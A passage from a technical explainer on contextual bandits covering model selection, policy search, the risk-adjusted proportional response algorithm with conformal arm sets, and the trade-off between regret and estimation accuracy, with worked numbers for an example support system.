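A designer can also respond to a failed test by allowing a more flexible model. *Model selection for contextual bandits* (2019) explains why this is harder than in ordinary statistics, where an analyst compares models on a fixed dataset. A bandit system has to find the right class of models while making decisions it can't take back. Richer classes also require more exploration. If γ rises as fast as a simple class permits, the log may contain too few exploratory actions to fit a complex one.

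Krishnamurthy and Athey (2021), in *Optimal Model Selection in Contextual Bandits with Many Classes via Offline Oracles*, start from the observation that no single class is best for the whole run. Simple classes have low noise and win early, and flexible ones have low model error and win later. Their algorithm holds a list of classes ordered by complexity. After each epoch it does the following:

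1. It chooses a reward model from the whole list by an ordinary model-selection method, such as checking candidates on held-out data.
2. It tests each class that is still in play, and permanently removes those that fail.
3. It sets γ for the simplest remaining class.

The test in step 2 fits one model from the classes up to the one under test and another from the full list, then compares their squared errors on held-out records. This avoids the difficulty with measuring model error directly. Noise affects both models' errors equally, so the difference between them shows how much the simpler class is missing. A class fails if its error is larger by more than

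4ξ + (26/3) · ln(6/ζ)/n

where ξ is the noise rate of the class under test, ζ is the allowed probability of a mistake and n is the number of held-out records.

Suppose the simple class predicts 0.30 for D and the full list contains a model that correctly predicts 0.55. If D is chosen with probability 0.04, the difference in squared error is 0.04 · 0.25² = 0.0025, and with ζ = 0.05 the second term alone requires about 16,600 held-out records. If D is chosen with probability 0.0048, the difference is 0.0003 and the second term requires about 138,000 records. The policy-value test needs far fewer rounds because it compares the 0.25 error on D with the noise in the estimate for D.

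If one of the d-dimensional classes contains the truth, the regret is at most of order d² + √(KdT) up to logarithms, and the bound depends only logarithmically on the number of classes. The d² term covers the rounds in which the sampling rule may make a wrong class look right, for example by almost never drawing D. It disappears if no sampling rule can do this, a condition the paper calls clear misspecification. The paper leaves changes in the distribution over the run to future work. A later version, written with Propp, supplied the core idea for the policy-value test in *Proportional Response*.

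### Searching over policies without a reward model

The remaining approach removes the reward model from the decision. Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues (2014), in *Taming the Monster*, fix a class of N policies and estimate each one by inverse propensity weighting. In each round their algorithm draws a policy from a weighted mixture and takes the action it recommends. It then smooths the probabilities:

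p(a|x) = (1 − Kμ) · (total weight of the policies that choose a in x) + μ

This is uniform mixing applied to a mixture of policies, so every action has a probability of at least μ. In each epoch, μ is the smaller of 1/(2K) and

√( ln(16τ²N/δ) / (Kτ) )

where τ is the number of rounds so far. For five replies, a thousand policies, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 rounds, this gives 0.0085. It has the same form as the floor derived from the off-policy error bound, with α = K and a larger logarithm.

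At the end of each epoch, the algorithm looks for weights that meet two conditions. The mixture's average estimated regret must be small, at most 200Kμ, and every policy must satisfy

V(p,π) ≤ 2K + (estimated regret of π) / (100μ)

with the average in the cover taken over past contexts. Good policies therefore get accurate estimates, and worse ones get less accurate estimates. Inverse gap weighting gives a bound of the same shape, K + γ · gap, without any search. Simchi-Levi and Xu show that their algorithm meets conditions of this kind automatically, but only if the reward model is correct. Policy search pays in computation to meet them without that assumption.

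Regret against the best policy in the class is at most of order √(KT · ln(TN/δ)), with no term for model error. In the support system, the wrong prediction for D would do no harm, since the algorithm never uses it. If "always D" is in the class, the algorithm will find it using the inverse propensity estimates. But the guarantee doesn't cover policies outside the class. In the example with the missing clue, if no policy in the class can use the clue, regret by this measure is zero, but users still lose 0.08 per round.

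The constants are conservative here too. After 100,000 rounds, the cover condition still requires each reply to have a probability of at least about 0.095. Meeting this requirement would lose about 0.07 per round if the predictions in the opening table were correct.

The method assumes a solver that finds the policy in the class with the highest total reward on a given set of records. An older algorithm with the same guarantee needed on the order of T⁵ calls to the solver in each round. Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues reduced this to about √(KT/ln(N/δ)) calls over the whole run, or roughly 200 for the support system, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bookkeeping takes on the order of (KT)^1.5 steps, which is 350 million for 100,000 rounds and 11 trillion for 100 million rounds. The mixture can contain as many policies as there were calls, and the system has to evaluate all of them in every round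 to compute a propensity. Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues prove that a much smaller mixture cannot always meet the cover condition.

They therefore tested a simplified version, Online Cover, which updates a few policies after every record. On a classification dataset of 781,265 news documents, Online Cover had an error rate of 5.3%, against 14.8% for ε-greedy and 12.8% for LinUCB. A classifier that saw every correct label had an error rate of 5.1%. Online Cover took 12 seconds and LinUCB took 59 hours. The comparison covers only one dataset, the best settings for each method were chosen afterwards, and the regret guarantee doesn't extend to the simplified version. The best setting for Online Cover used a single policy plus a small, shrinking amount of uniform sampling, so on this dataset mixing several policies gave no improvement over a greedy policy with a minimum probability for every action.

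## Risk-adjusted proportional response, step by step

Inverse gap weighting computes each action's probability directly from its predicted gap. Risk-adjusted proportional response (RAPR), the algorithm that Krishnamurthy and colleagues built around their policy-value test, first builds sets of the actions that could still be best in each context, and then draws an action from one of them. Like inverse gap weighting, it needs only a fitted reward model, but it is designed to keep the optimal cover small, so that the logged data provide good evidence about the best policy even though that policy is unknown.

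The "risk" in the name is the chance that a set leaves out the best policy's action, not the variation in rewards that risk-averse objectives address.

### One epoch of the algorithm

Each epoch doubles the length of the run so far. The first ends after round 3, and later ones end after rounds 6, 12, 24 and so on, so every epoch divides evenly into three parts. The support system's 100,000 rounds would take 17 epochs, with the run stopping 1,696 rounds into the last. In the first epoch, the system draws all actions uniformly. At the end of each epoch, the algorithm does the following:

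1. It splits the epoch's records at random into three equal parts.
2. It fits a new reward model to the first part.
3. From the model's predictions, it defines a set of candidate actions for every context and every level of accepted risk.
4. It measures the average size of these sets on the second part and uses the result to choose the risk adjustment η.
5. It combines the sets into the kernel for the next epoch.
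6. It runs the policy-value test on the third part, and if the model fails, it keeps the current kernel for the rest of the run.

The split matters because a model looks more accurate on its own training data than on new data, so a test on the first part would be too easy to pass. Step 4 uses only the contexts in the second part, not their rewards. A designer with an archive of past contexts from the same distribution could use it to measure the set sizes and fit the model to two thirds of the epoch, although the published algorithm does not do this.

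Apart from the test, the computation per epoch is one regression and a binary search for η.

### Which actions could still be best

Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the candidate sets conformal arm sets. Leaving out two details for the moment, the set for context x at accepted risk ζ is

C(x,ζ) = all actions whose predicted gap in x is at most W/ζ

The width W is 20√(αξ), where ξ is the noise rate and α is the algorithm's current upper bound on the optimal cover. Apart from the factor of 20, this is the previous sections' bound on the model's error in valuing a well-covered policy. A smaller accepted risk gives a larger set.

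For the support system, take W = 0.04. That is about √(αξ) for α = 15, a thousand policies and 100,000 rounds, so it corresponds to a width without the 20. The sets are then as follows:

| Accepted risk ζ | Largest gap allowed | Set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | A, B |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | A, B, C |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | all five |

In the full definition, an action belongs to the set only if its gap is small enough under every model so far. The threshold for the model from epoch j is 2j²Wⱼ/ζ, where Wⱼ is the model's width. At a given ζ, the sets can therefore only shrink from one epoch to the next. The choice of η depends on this, because a limit on the sets' average size then still holds in later epochs. The action with the highest estimate under the latest model is always included, even if its gap was large under an earlier model, so no set is ever empty.

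The kernel depends on all the models, so a designer who wants to recompute propensities later has to keep every model. Recording the propensity in each round is simpler.

### Why the sets contain the best action in most contexts

Let π* be the best policy in the class. In each context, the model assigns a nonnegative gap to the action π* chooses. The sets work if this gap averages at most W over contexts.

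**Markov's inequality.** Let s be the share of contexts in which the gap exceeds W/ζ. These contexts alone contribute at least s · W/ζ to the average, and no other context can lower it. Therefore

s · W/ζ ≤ average gap ≤ W, and so s ≤ ζ

The set omits π*'s action only in contexts where the gap exceeds W/ζ, so it contains that action in at least a fraction 1 − ζ of contexts.

With several models, the algorithm gives the model for epoch j a risk of ζ/(2j²). The same argument applies to each model, and the risks add up to at most about 0.82ζ, however many epochs there are.

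**Why the average gap is small.** Write M(π) for the model's value of a policy and π̂ for the policy that always takes the model's favourite. The average gap of π* is

M(π̂) − M(π*) = [M(π̂) − R(π̂)] + [R(π̂) − R(π*)] + [R(π*) − M(π*)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative because π* is the best policy in the class and the class contains π̂. The average gap is therefore at most the sum of two errors, one in the model's value for π̂ and one in its value for π*. Krishnamurthy and colleagues bound these errors by induction over the epochs and get an average gap of at most

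12√(αξ) + 6.5√ξ

Since α is at least 1, this is at most 18.5√(αξ), which they round up to 20√(αξ). The bound holds with high probability for as long as the models pass the policy-value test, even if the model class cannot represent the true rewards.

To see how tight the guarantee is, suppose reply E solves 91% of problems for one user in ten and only 1% for everyone else, for whom A is the best reply. The model's features don't distinguish the two groups, so its best prediction for E is still 0.10, with a gap of 0.40. A policy in the class does distinguish them and offers E to the first group and A to the rest, so its average gap is 0.1 · 0.40 = 0.04, which equals W. At an accepted risk of 0.5, the sets contain only A and B, so they miss the best action for 10% of users, well below the 50% that the guarantee allows. At a risk just above 0.1, they also miss it for 10% of users, so the guarantee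 is almost exact. At 0.1 or below, they include E.

The guarantee fails if the model misjudges the best policy by too much. If D is the best reply for every user but the model predicts 0.30 for it, the policy "always D" has an average gap of 0.20, which is five times W. Every set with an accepted risk above 0.2 then leaves out D for every user, and the designer has to rely on the policy-value test to expose the error and on the kernel to keep drawing D.

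### Confidence intervals and prediction sets

Optimistic rules such as LinUCB and RegCB also identify the actions that could be best, but they use confidence intervals for the reward of each action in each context. In problems without contexts, successive elimination permanently drops an action once its interval lies below that of a better one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe RAPR as a generalisation of successive elimination, but RAPR never drops an action completely, because its sets can be wrong in some contexts.

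Giving up the guarantee for each context makes the sets much smaller in some problems. In the earlier example, an optimistic rule tries the worse of two actions once in each of a thousand contexts. Suppose that this action has a reward of 1 in a single context, where the other has a reward of 1/2, and that the model predicts 0 for it everywhere. The best policy then beats always choosing the other action by only 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005 on average, and a conformal arm set can leave out the worse action everywhere and be wrong in 0.1% of contexts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that pointwise intervals need a correct model class and can be exponentially wide for some classes, while the width of their sets grows only polynomially with the complexity of the class.

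The disadvantage is that the missed contexts may all belong to one group. If 5% of users write from mobile phones, sets with an accepted risk of 0.05 could miss the best reply for all of them. This matters less when the designer evaluates a policy by its average performance, as *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) does with expected regret during deployment. A designer who needs a guarantee for mobile users has to build and check the sets for that group separately.

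The word "conformal" comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that produce a set of likely outcomes guaranteed to contain the actual one a stated share of the time. *Conformal bandits* (2025) applies this idea to bandits and measures coverage by how often the observed reward falls inside its interval. This interval must allow for the noise in a single outcome. In the support system, reply A succeeds half the time, so a 90% prediction set for one attempt must contain both success and failure, even after a million rounds. A conformal arm set instead covers the best policy's action, which is fixed once the context is known, so the set can shrink to one action as data accumulates.

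The difference affects how a designer can use the sets. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) starts from a set of likely outcomes for each action and considers the rule of choosing the action whose worst likely outcome is best. With yes-or-no rewards, the worst case in the support system is failure for all five replies, so this rule cannot choose between them. The rule is more useful when outcomes vary by degrees.

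Both kinds of set guarantee coverage only on average over contexts. Conformal prediction normally sets the width of its intervals by checking past predictions against outcomes, whereas RAPR computes its width from a theoretical noise rate. RAPR's coverage therefore depends on whether that rate is right for the regression method in use.

### From sets to probabilities

No fixed level of risk works well if the designer draws uniformly from the corresponding set. With a risk of 0.5, the support system would offer only A and B and log nothing about the other three. With a risk of 0.1, it would sample all five uniformly and lose 0.144 per round if the predictions are right.

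RAPR instead draws the level of risk at random. In each round, the system does the following:

1. It draws a number β uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. If β is above 1/2, it replaces β with 1/2.
3. It draws an action uniformly from the set C(x, β/η).

An action is in the set when its gap times β is at most ηW. With η = 1, that means a gap times β of at most 0.04, so C enters the set when β is at most 0.4, D at 0.2 and E at 0.1:

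| β | Chance | Set | Probability added to each action in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.4 | 0.6 | A, B | 0.300 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | A, B, C | 0.067 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | A, B, C, D | 0.025 |
| below 0.1 | 0.1 | all five | 0.020 |

Adding up the last column gives 0.412 each for A and B, 0.112 for C, 0.045 for D and 0.020 for E. Doubling η doubles the threshold to 0.08, so C belongs to every set, D enters at 0.4 and E at 0.2. The next table compares both kernels with inverse gap weighting at γ = 64, which has the same expected loss as RAPR at η = 1.

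| | Gap | RAPR, η = 1 | RAPR, η = 2 | Inverse gap weighting, γ = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.412 | 0.290 | 0.664 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.412 | 0.290 | 0.159 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.112 | 0.290 | 0.088 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.056 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| Expected loss per round | | 0.036 | 0.069 | 0.036 |

RAPR mostly explores actions that the data can't yet separate. For the same loss, the cover of "always B" is 2.4 under RAPR and 6.3 under inverse gap weighting. But the cover of "always D" is 22 under RAPR and 18 under inverse gap weighting, and the cover of "always E" is 50 under RAPR and 31 under inverse gap weighting. If the designer mainly distrusts the model's low predictions, inverse gap weighting gives better evidence in this example.

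RAPR also handles near-ties more smoothly. If new data puts B slightly ahead of A, both stay in every set and their probabilities stay equal, whereas under the other rules the favourite's extra probability moves from A to B.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues call random β the proportional response principle. A draw at a small β can be expensive, since the gap of the chosen action may be as large as ηW/β, but small values of β are rare in the same proportion. The predicted loss is easy to bound. In the half of rounds with β above 1/2, it is at most 2ηW, and for smaller β it is at most ηW/β or 1, whichever is less. Averaging over β gives

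predicted loss per round ≤ ηW · (2 + ln(1/(2ηW)))

For the support system, the bound is 0.18 at η = 1 and 0.31 at η = 2. These values are several times the actual figures because the bound is calculated as if every draw took the worst action the set allows.

Capping β at 1/2 means that half of all draws come from a single set, C(x, 1/(2η)), here called the core set. Each action in it therefore has a probability of at least one half divided by the size of the set. Without the cap, some actions in the core set would drop out at higher values of β, and this bound would no longer hold.

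The log must record the total probability p(a|x), added up over all values of β, not just the probability of the draw from the set in use. When E comes up, that draw has probability 1/5, but E can be drawn only when β is at most 0.1, which happens in one round out of ten. The correct propensity is therefore 0.020, and an estimate of "always E" based on 1/5 would come out at a tenth of the true value. The system can compute the propensity exactly by sorting the values of β at which each action enters.

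### The floor built into the kernel

The kernel guarantees a minimum probability for every action. Take an action outside the core set with gap g. It is in the set whenever β is at most ηW/g, which happens with that same probability, and the set never has more than K actions. So

p(a|x) ≥ ηW / (K · g)

For E, the lower bound is 0.04/(5 · 0.4) = 0.02, which is exact because every set that contains E contains all five replies. For D, the bound is 0.04, slightly below the actual 0.045, because half of the sets that contain D have only four members. Every action in the core set has a probability of at least 1/K.

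For large gaps, the bound has the same form as inverse gap weighting with γ = K/(ηW), which is 125 here. When earlier models are included, the bound is the smallest value, across the models, of 2j²Wⱼ divided by the gap under model j, so a single model that ranks an action very low can reduce that action's probability.

Since gaps are at most 1, every action in every context has a probability of at least ηW/K. In the support system, that is 0.008, which is above the 0.0048 needed to compare a thousand policies. The minimum is also high enough in general. The algorithm sets α = 3K/η, so ηW/K equals 3W/α, and with W = 20√(αξ) it is at least 60√(ξ/α). The floor derived earlier from the two sources of estimation error was √(ξ/α), so the kernel's minimum probability would be three times that floor even without the factor of 20 in W.

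E's probability of 0.020 is still below the 0.024 that the designer wanted for C, D and E. Raising it to 0.024 by taking probability from A, as with inverse gap weighting, reduces the expected number of solved problems by 0.004 · 0.40 = 0.0016 per round, or about 160 over the run.

### Choosing η

Raising η makes the sets larger, which lowers the risk of leaving out the best action. But larger sets also spread the draws over more actions, so those already in the core set get fewer. A bound on the optimal cover gives the right balance.

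In contexts where the action of π* is in the core set, its probability is at least 1/(2 · size), so 1/p is at most twice the size of the set. In the other contexts, the floor gives 1/p ≤ K · gap/(ηW). The average gap of π* is at most W, so these contexts add at most K/η to the average. Together,

optimal cover ≤ 2 · (average size of the core set) + K/η

As η increases, the first term grows and the second shrinks. The algorithm picks the largest η for which the average size is at most K/η. The bound is then at most 3K/η, and this becomes the new value of α.

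In the support system at η = 1, the core set has two actions, fewer than K/η = 5, so the condition holds. At η = 2, it has three actions, more than K/η = 2.5, so the rule excludes η = 2. If the algorithm accepted η = 2 anyway, α would be 7.5, but the bound only guarantees a cover of at most 2 · 3 + 2.5 = 8.5. Later sets would be too narrow for their stated risk.

Whether a larger η would have improved the log depends on how good the model is. If A is the best reply for everyone, increasing η from 1 to 2 raises the optimal cover from 2.4 to 3.4, which makes the evidence about A worse. If E is the best reply for one user in ten, as in the earlier example, the cover falls from 7.2 to 5.6. In both cases the expected loss under the model's predictions almost doubles, from 0.036 to 0.069.

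The actual rule is more cautious. Instead of the average size, it uses an upper estimate with two additions. One is an extra 1, in case the latest favourite isn't in the set for other reasons. The other is an allowance for sampling error,

K · √( ln(8n(m+1)²/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of records in the second part of epoch m. After the support system's last full epoch, n is 16,384 and the allowance is 0.12 for δ = 0.05. At η = 1 the estimate is 3.1, well below 5. The algorithm can raise η to just under 1.25, where K/η is 4. At 1.25, C joins the core set, the estimate rises to 4.1 and the condition fails. With η just under 1.25, A and B have probabilities of 0.390, C has 0.140, D 0.056 and E 0.025, and the expected loss is 0.043 per round.

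η also may not exceed √(ωK/α), where ω is a trade-off parameter that the designer sets between 1 and K to limit the extra regret. Substituting α = 3K/η, with the current η, turns this cap into √(ωη/3). Since η starts at 1, it can rise only if ω is above 3, and even then it can never pass ω/3. With five actions, ω is at most 5, so η stays below 1.67 and cannot reach 2 whatever the sets look like. In the example, η can reach nearly 1.25 in one step only if ω is at least 4.7. With ω = 5, the cap for that step is 1.29.

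η never decreases during the run, and each increase makes the next one easier. A larger η lowers α, which narrows the next epoch's sets. Suppose the support system ran for another epoch of twice the length at η = 1.25. The lower α would reduce W from 0.040 to 0.036, and the extra data would reduce it to 0.025. The core set would still hold only A and B, and η could rise to the new cap of 1.44. When the model clearly separates the best action from the rest, the core sets are small, and the algorithm can use the spare probability to guard against a mistake in the model.

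One value of η applies to all contexts, and the condition limits only the average size of the sets. Users for whom all five replies look alike may have core sets of five, provided most other users have small ones. The kernel in Qin and Zhang's later epoch method instead satisfies its conditions for low regret and good coverage separately in every context.

### Constants, changing users and unused structure

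The published constants are far too large for most systems. After an epoch of 32,768 rounds, with α = 15 and a thousand policies, the width W is 20 · 0.176 = 3.5. No gap between success rates can exceed 1, so every set contains every action and the kernel samples uniformly. To leave E out of the core set, W must be below 0.20, which takes an epoch of about 10 million rounds. The factor 2j² for the latest model raises the requirement to over a hundred trillion rounds. With these constants, the support system would sample uniformly throughout its run and lose about 14,400 solved problems.

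Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the 20 with 1 in their own simulations. A designer can tune W, as with γ. The proof then no longer guarantees the stated coverage, but the inverse propensity estimates remain unbiased and the floor of ηW/K still holds. After each epoch, the designer can also check the assumption behind the coverage by taking the policy with the best inverse propensity estimate among those with enough data and averaging its predicted gap over the logged contexts. If the average is well above W, as the 0.20 for "always D" would be, the sets are too narrow.

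The guarantee also assumes that contexts come from one fixed distribution. In the example where E is the best reply for one user in ten, sets containing only A and B miss the best action for 10% of users. If a new product raises the share of these users to 40%, the same sets miss the best action for 40%, and the best policy's average gap is 0.16, four times W. The next epoch's model would partly correct this, because E would succeed more often in the log. But η would not decrease, and the test may already have frozen the kernel.

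The sets also don't depend on which policies the designer is comparing. Suppose the only candidates are "always A" and "always C". RAPR would still draw B, D and E, and at η = 1 these three account for about 70% of the expected loss. Here the designer can remove them. The problem is harder to fix when the policies differ for only a few users, because exploration is then useful only for those users. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm that uses the structure of the policy class, but it needs a large set of contexts before the run and a lot of computation and memory during it. They leave combining this structure with conformal arm sets to future work, and suggest that doing so might avoid the conflict between simple and cumulative regret for some policy classes.

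## Choosing how much regret to pay for better estimates

RAPR's trade-off parameter ω limits how much regret the system may spend on a smaller optimal cover. A constant floor involves a similar exchange, and the arithmetic is simpler. Suppose the support system draws each of B, C, D and E with probability p and A otherwise, and the model's predictions are right. The four gaps add up to 0.72, so over T rounds

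regret = 0.72 · p · T

variance of the estimate for "always B" ≈ 0.48 / (p · T)

The product of the two is 0.35 for any p and T. With a floor of 0.02 and 100,000 rounds, the system solves 1,440 fewer problems and the standard error is 0.015. Halving the standard error requires raising the floor to 0.08, which quadruples the loss to 5,760 problems.

A longer run doesn't reduce the total regret needed for the estimate. With 400,000 rounds and a floor of 0.005, the system still draws B 2,000 times and loses 1,440 solved problems, but the loss is spread over more users.

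The floors that the designer worked out earlier, 0.10 for B and 0.024 for each of C, D and E, lose 1,880 solved problems. B accounts for 200 of these, C for 240, D for 480 and E for 960. About half of the regret therefore comes from collecting evidence about E, the reply that the model ranks last. For a fixed total regret, the sum of the four variances is smallest when each floor is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the reply's success rate to its gap. For a regret of 1,880, these floors are 0.124 for B, 0.051 for C, 0.031 for D and 0.013 for E, and the sum is about 40% smaller than with equal floors that have the same total regret. However, these floors depend on the predicted gaps, so they collect the least evidence about E, where a large mistake by the model would matter most.

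### A floor that falls during the run

Many sampling rules let the floor fall over time. Under FALCON's schedule for γ, for example, it falls roughly as 1/√t. Suppose in general that the floor in round t is p₁ · t^(−s), with s between 0 and 1. Adding up the rounds gives approximately

regret ≈ 0.72 · p₁ · T^(1−s) / (1 − s)

variance ≈ 0.48 / ( p₁ · (1 + s) · T^(1−s) )

Regret grows as T^(1−s), and the standard error shrinks as T^(−(1−s)/2). The table shows three values of s for the support system, which starts with uniform sampling (p₁ = 0.2) and runs for 100,000 rounds.

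| s | Floor in the last round | Draws of B | Regret | Standard error for "always B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 20,000 | 14,400 | 0.005 |
| 1/4 | 0.011 | 1,500 | 1,080 | 0.018 |
| 1/2 | 0.0006 | 126 | 91 | 0.071 |

The product of regret and variance is now 0.35/(1 − s²), which still doesn't depend on T. At s = 1/2 it is a third larger than with a constant floor because the late rounds have the largest weights. Giving each round a weight proportional to its floor removes this increase. At s = 1, regret grows only with the logarithm of T, but the variance of the equally weighted estimate does not shrink as T grows.

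The floor also has to stay high enough to compare many policies. For a thousand policies and a cover of 5, it must be at least √(ln(4N/δ)/(αT)), which is about 1.5/√T. A floor of 0.2/√t is too low by a factor of 7.5 at the end of a run of any length. With s = 1/4, the floor meets the requirement in any run longer than about 3,200 rounds.

### Limits that hold for every method

One might hope that a cleverer sampling rule or estimator would improve on this product. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, showed that none can do so by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They studied bandits without contexts and measured the error in the estimated treatment effect, which is the difference between the average rewards of two actions. For every method, some problem exists where

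average error × √regret ≥ a constant

A design is Pareto optimal if no other design improves one of the two quantities without making the other worse. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the Pareto-optimal designs are those that keep this product constant in every problem.

The proof, in Simchi-Levi and Wang's *Online Appendix for "Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design"*, compares two problems that differ only in the average reward of the worse action. A method with low regret rarely draws that action, so its log looks nearly the same in both problems, and any estimate must be wrong in at least one of them. If the gap is ξ and the regret is R, the average error in one of the two problems is at least ¼ · √(3ξ/(32R)). For a gap of 0.4 and a regret of 100, this lower bound is about 0.005. In practice the error would be about ten times larger, since that regret allows only 250 draws of the worse action.

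Their algorithm reaches the limit with a minimum probability that falls over time. Once an action's estimated reward is clearly behind, the algorithm draws it with a probability proportional to t^(−α), where α has the same role as s above. In 1,000 simulated runs with a true gap of 1.6, the average estimate stayed within 1% of the truth even at α = 1. Individual estimates varied more as α rose, as is usual for unbiased estimates based on few draws. The journal version of *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* extends the design to trials that assign participants in a few large batches.

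Contexts make accurate estimates more expensive. Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Beyond ATE*, consider two treatments whose effects vary smoothly with d features of the user. Let E be the squared error of the estimated effect, averaged over users. They proved that, up to logarithms, regret must be at least

H · E^(−(2+d)/2)

where H depends on how much the treatments differ across users. The bound holds for the problem at hand or for one with similar effects. If d were 0, regret times squared error would be constant, as in the support system. With one feature, halving the typical error multiplies the regret by 8, and with three features by 32, because the experimenter needs separate evidence for each region of the feature space.

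Their algorithm uses the first half of the run to divide users into groups with similar effect sizes and to find the better treatment for each group. In the second half it runs a small randomised trial in each group, with assignment probabilities that depend on the effect size and on how much regret the designer accepts. This works better than an even split because assigning the worse treatment adds more regret in groups where the treatments differ more. It also works better than pure regret minimisation, because every method incurs some minimum regret in finding the better treatment, and once a design reaches that minimum, giving up more accuracy doesn't reduce regret further. But the designer can't learn the minimum from a finite run, so only part of the theoretical frontier is achievable in practice.

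Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi also found that the policy chosen after the run is equally good, up to logarithmic factors, however much regret the designer accepts. Choosing between two treatments takes far less data than measuring the difference between them. In the support system, about 50 draws each of A and E are enough to show that E is worse, because the gap of 0.40 is then nearly five standard errors. Estimating the gap to within 0.01 takes thousands of draws.

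In some problems, low regret and accurate estimates don't conflict. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (2024) cites a result by Duan and colleagues that regret and estimation error can both be as small as possible if the contexts are diverse enough. This is presumably for the same reason that greedy rules can succeed when contexts vary.

### Mixing rules and the even split

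A simple way to reach these rates is to run any low-regret method and occasionally replace its choice with a random one. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) does this for systems that choose several actions at once, such as a set of articles for one page. In round t, the rule picks a set uniformly at random with probability 1/(2t^α). Over n rounds, the error of the estimated differences between sets shrinks as n^(−(1−α)/2). Observing a separate reward for each item in the set reduces this error but does not change the order of the regret.

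Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, combine regret and estimation error in one objective and propose three rules whose combined loss shrinks as N^(−1/3) over N rounds. The same rate appears if the designer of the support system minimises the regret per round plus the standard error for "always B":

0.72 · p + √( 0.48 / (p · T) )

If the minimum probability p is chosen to make the sum of the regret per round and the standard error as small as possible, both p and the sum are proportional to T^(−1/3), where T is the number of rounds. For 100,000 rounds, p is 0.013, the total regret is about 950 and the standard error is 0.019. A designer who cares more about accuracy can multiply the standard error in the sum by a constant greater than 1.

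One of the three rules solves for the best allocation numerically at almost every step. The other two use a fixed formula to mix exploratory draws into an existing bandit method. In simulations, the numerical rule generally had the lowest combined loss. Of the two simpler rules, one did well when the best action was clearly ahead, and the other did well when the top actions were close and the noise differed between actions. The simpler rules make sense for a company that runs thousands of experiments a year, since they reuse software it already has and need no solver.

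When accuracy is the only goal, adaptive sampling may not be worth the trouble. Lin and colleagues compare an even split with Neyman allocation, which gives each action a share of the draws in proportion to the standard deviation σ of its rewards. If the experimenter knows the standard deviations, the squared errors of the K averages add up to

even split: K · Σ σ² / N

Neyman allocation: (Σ σ)² / N

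The two totals are equal if every action has the same σ. In the support system, σ is between 0.46 and 0.50 for A to D and 0.30 for E, so Neyman allocation reduces the total by less than 3%. An adaptive design would have to estimate the standard deviations from early data, which could easily cancel that gain. With two replies that succeed 50% and 1% of the time, the reduction would be 31%, and a pilot phase to estimate the standard deviations could be worthwhile.

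### What the parameter ω buys

The results so far concern how accurately the designer can estimate rewards. The parameter ω instead concerns simple regret, the shortfall of the policy the designer finally picks. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved three theorems about it.

**Cumulative regret.** For N candidate reward functions and policies, with L = ln(N/δ), RAPR's cumulative regret is at most of order

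√(ωKTL) + √(ωKB) · T

up to logarithmic factors. At ω = 1 and with a correct model, this is nearly the best possible worst-case bound. A larger ω can make it up to √ω times larger, but only if the algorithm has also lowered its bound on the optimal cover.

The square root comes from two effects of the risk adjustment η. Raising η increases the predicted loss per round in proportion to ηW, where W is the width of the conformal arm sets. But it also lowers the cover bound α = 3K/η, and W is proportional to √α, so the loss grows only as √η. Simple regret is of order √(αξ), which is proportional to 1/√η. The algorithm caps η at ω/3, so the factor by which the loss rises and the factor by which simple regret falls are both at most about √(ω/3).

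With five actions and ω = 5, the cover bound can fall from 15 to 9 while the regret bound rises by at most 29%. With 50 actions and ω = 50, the cover bound can fall from 150 to 9, but the regret bound becomes about four times as large.

**Simple regret.** The gain from a larger ω depends on the problem. Suppose that in all but a fraction λ of contexts, at most b actions are within Δ of the best. The simple regret is then at most of order

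√( ξ · min( K, b + λK + K/ω + (K^1.5 · ω^0.5 / Δ) · √ξ′ ) )

where ξ′ is the noise rate from a few epochs earlier. The worst-case bound has K in place of the minimum. If one action is clearly best in every context, the model is correct and the run is long enough, the sum approaches 1 + K/ω, and the bound improves by a factor of order √ω.

For the support system, setting Δ just below 0.10 gives b = 2 (A and B) and λ = 0. At ω = 5, the sum is at least 3, so the bound improves by a factor of at most √(5/3) ≈ 1.3. The sum's last term is about 250√ξ′, even if the constants the theorem omits are 1. The sum is therefore below K = 5 only when √ξ′ is below 0.008, which requires an epoch of over a million rounds. Model error can prevent any improvement, because ξ′ in the bound never falls below 2B. With a typical error of 0.05, the last term stays above 17 however long the epoch is.

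The actual cover can be much smaller than the theorem's bound. In the earlier example at η = 1, the cover was 2.4 when A was the best reply, while the bound was 15.

**The lower bound.** No algorithm can avoid this exchange when the number of actions is large. Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider problems where the model is correct and the best action is ahead by at least 0.24 in every context. Suppose an algorithm guarantees, with probability at least 0.95, a simple regret of at most √(φ · ln F / T) on all of them, where F is the number of candidate reward functions. Then on some of these problems its cumulative regret is at least of order

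√(K/φ) · √(KT · ln F)

up to logarithms. At φ = K, this is the ordinary worst-case rate. At φ = K/ω, the simple regret guarantee is √ω times better and the cumulative regret √ω times worse, which matches RAPR for long runs.

### Rare contexts and hidden best actions

The proof uses an example with a better action in a rare context, and a smaller version of it fits the support system. Suppose half of the users belong to one large group and the rest to 100 small groups, each with 0.5% of all users. Reply A solves 60% of problems in every group. The other replies solve 50%, except that one of them may solve 70% in one small group.

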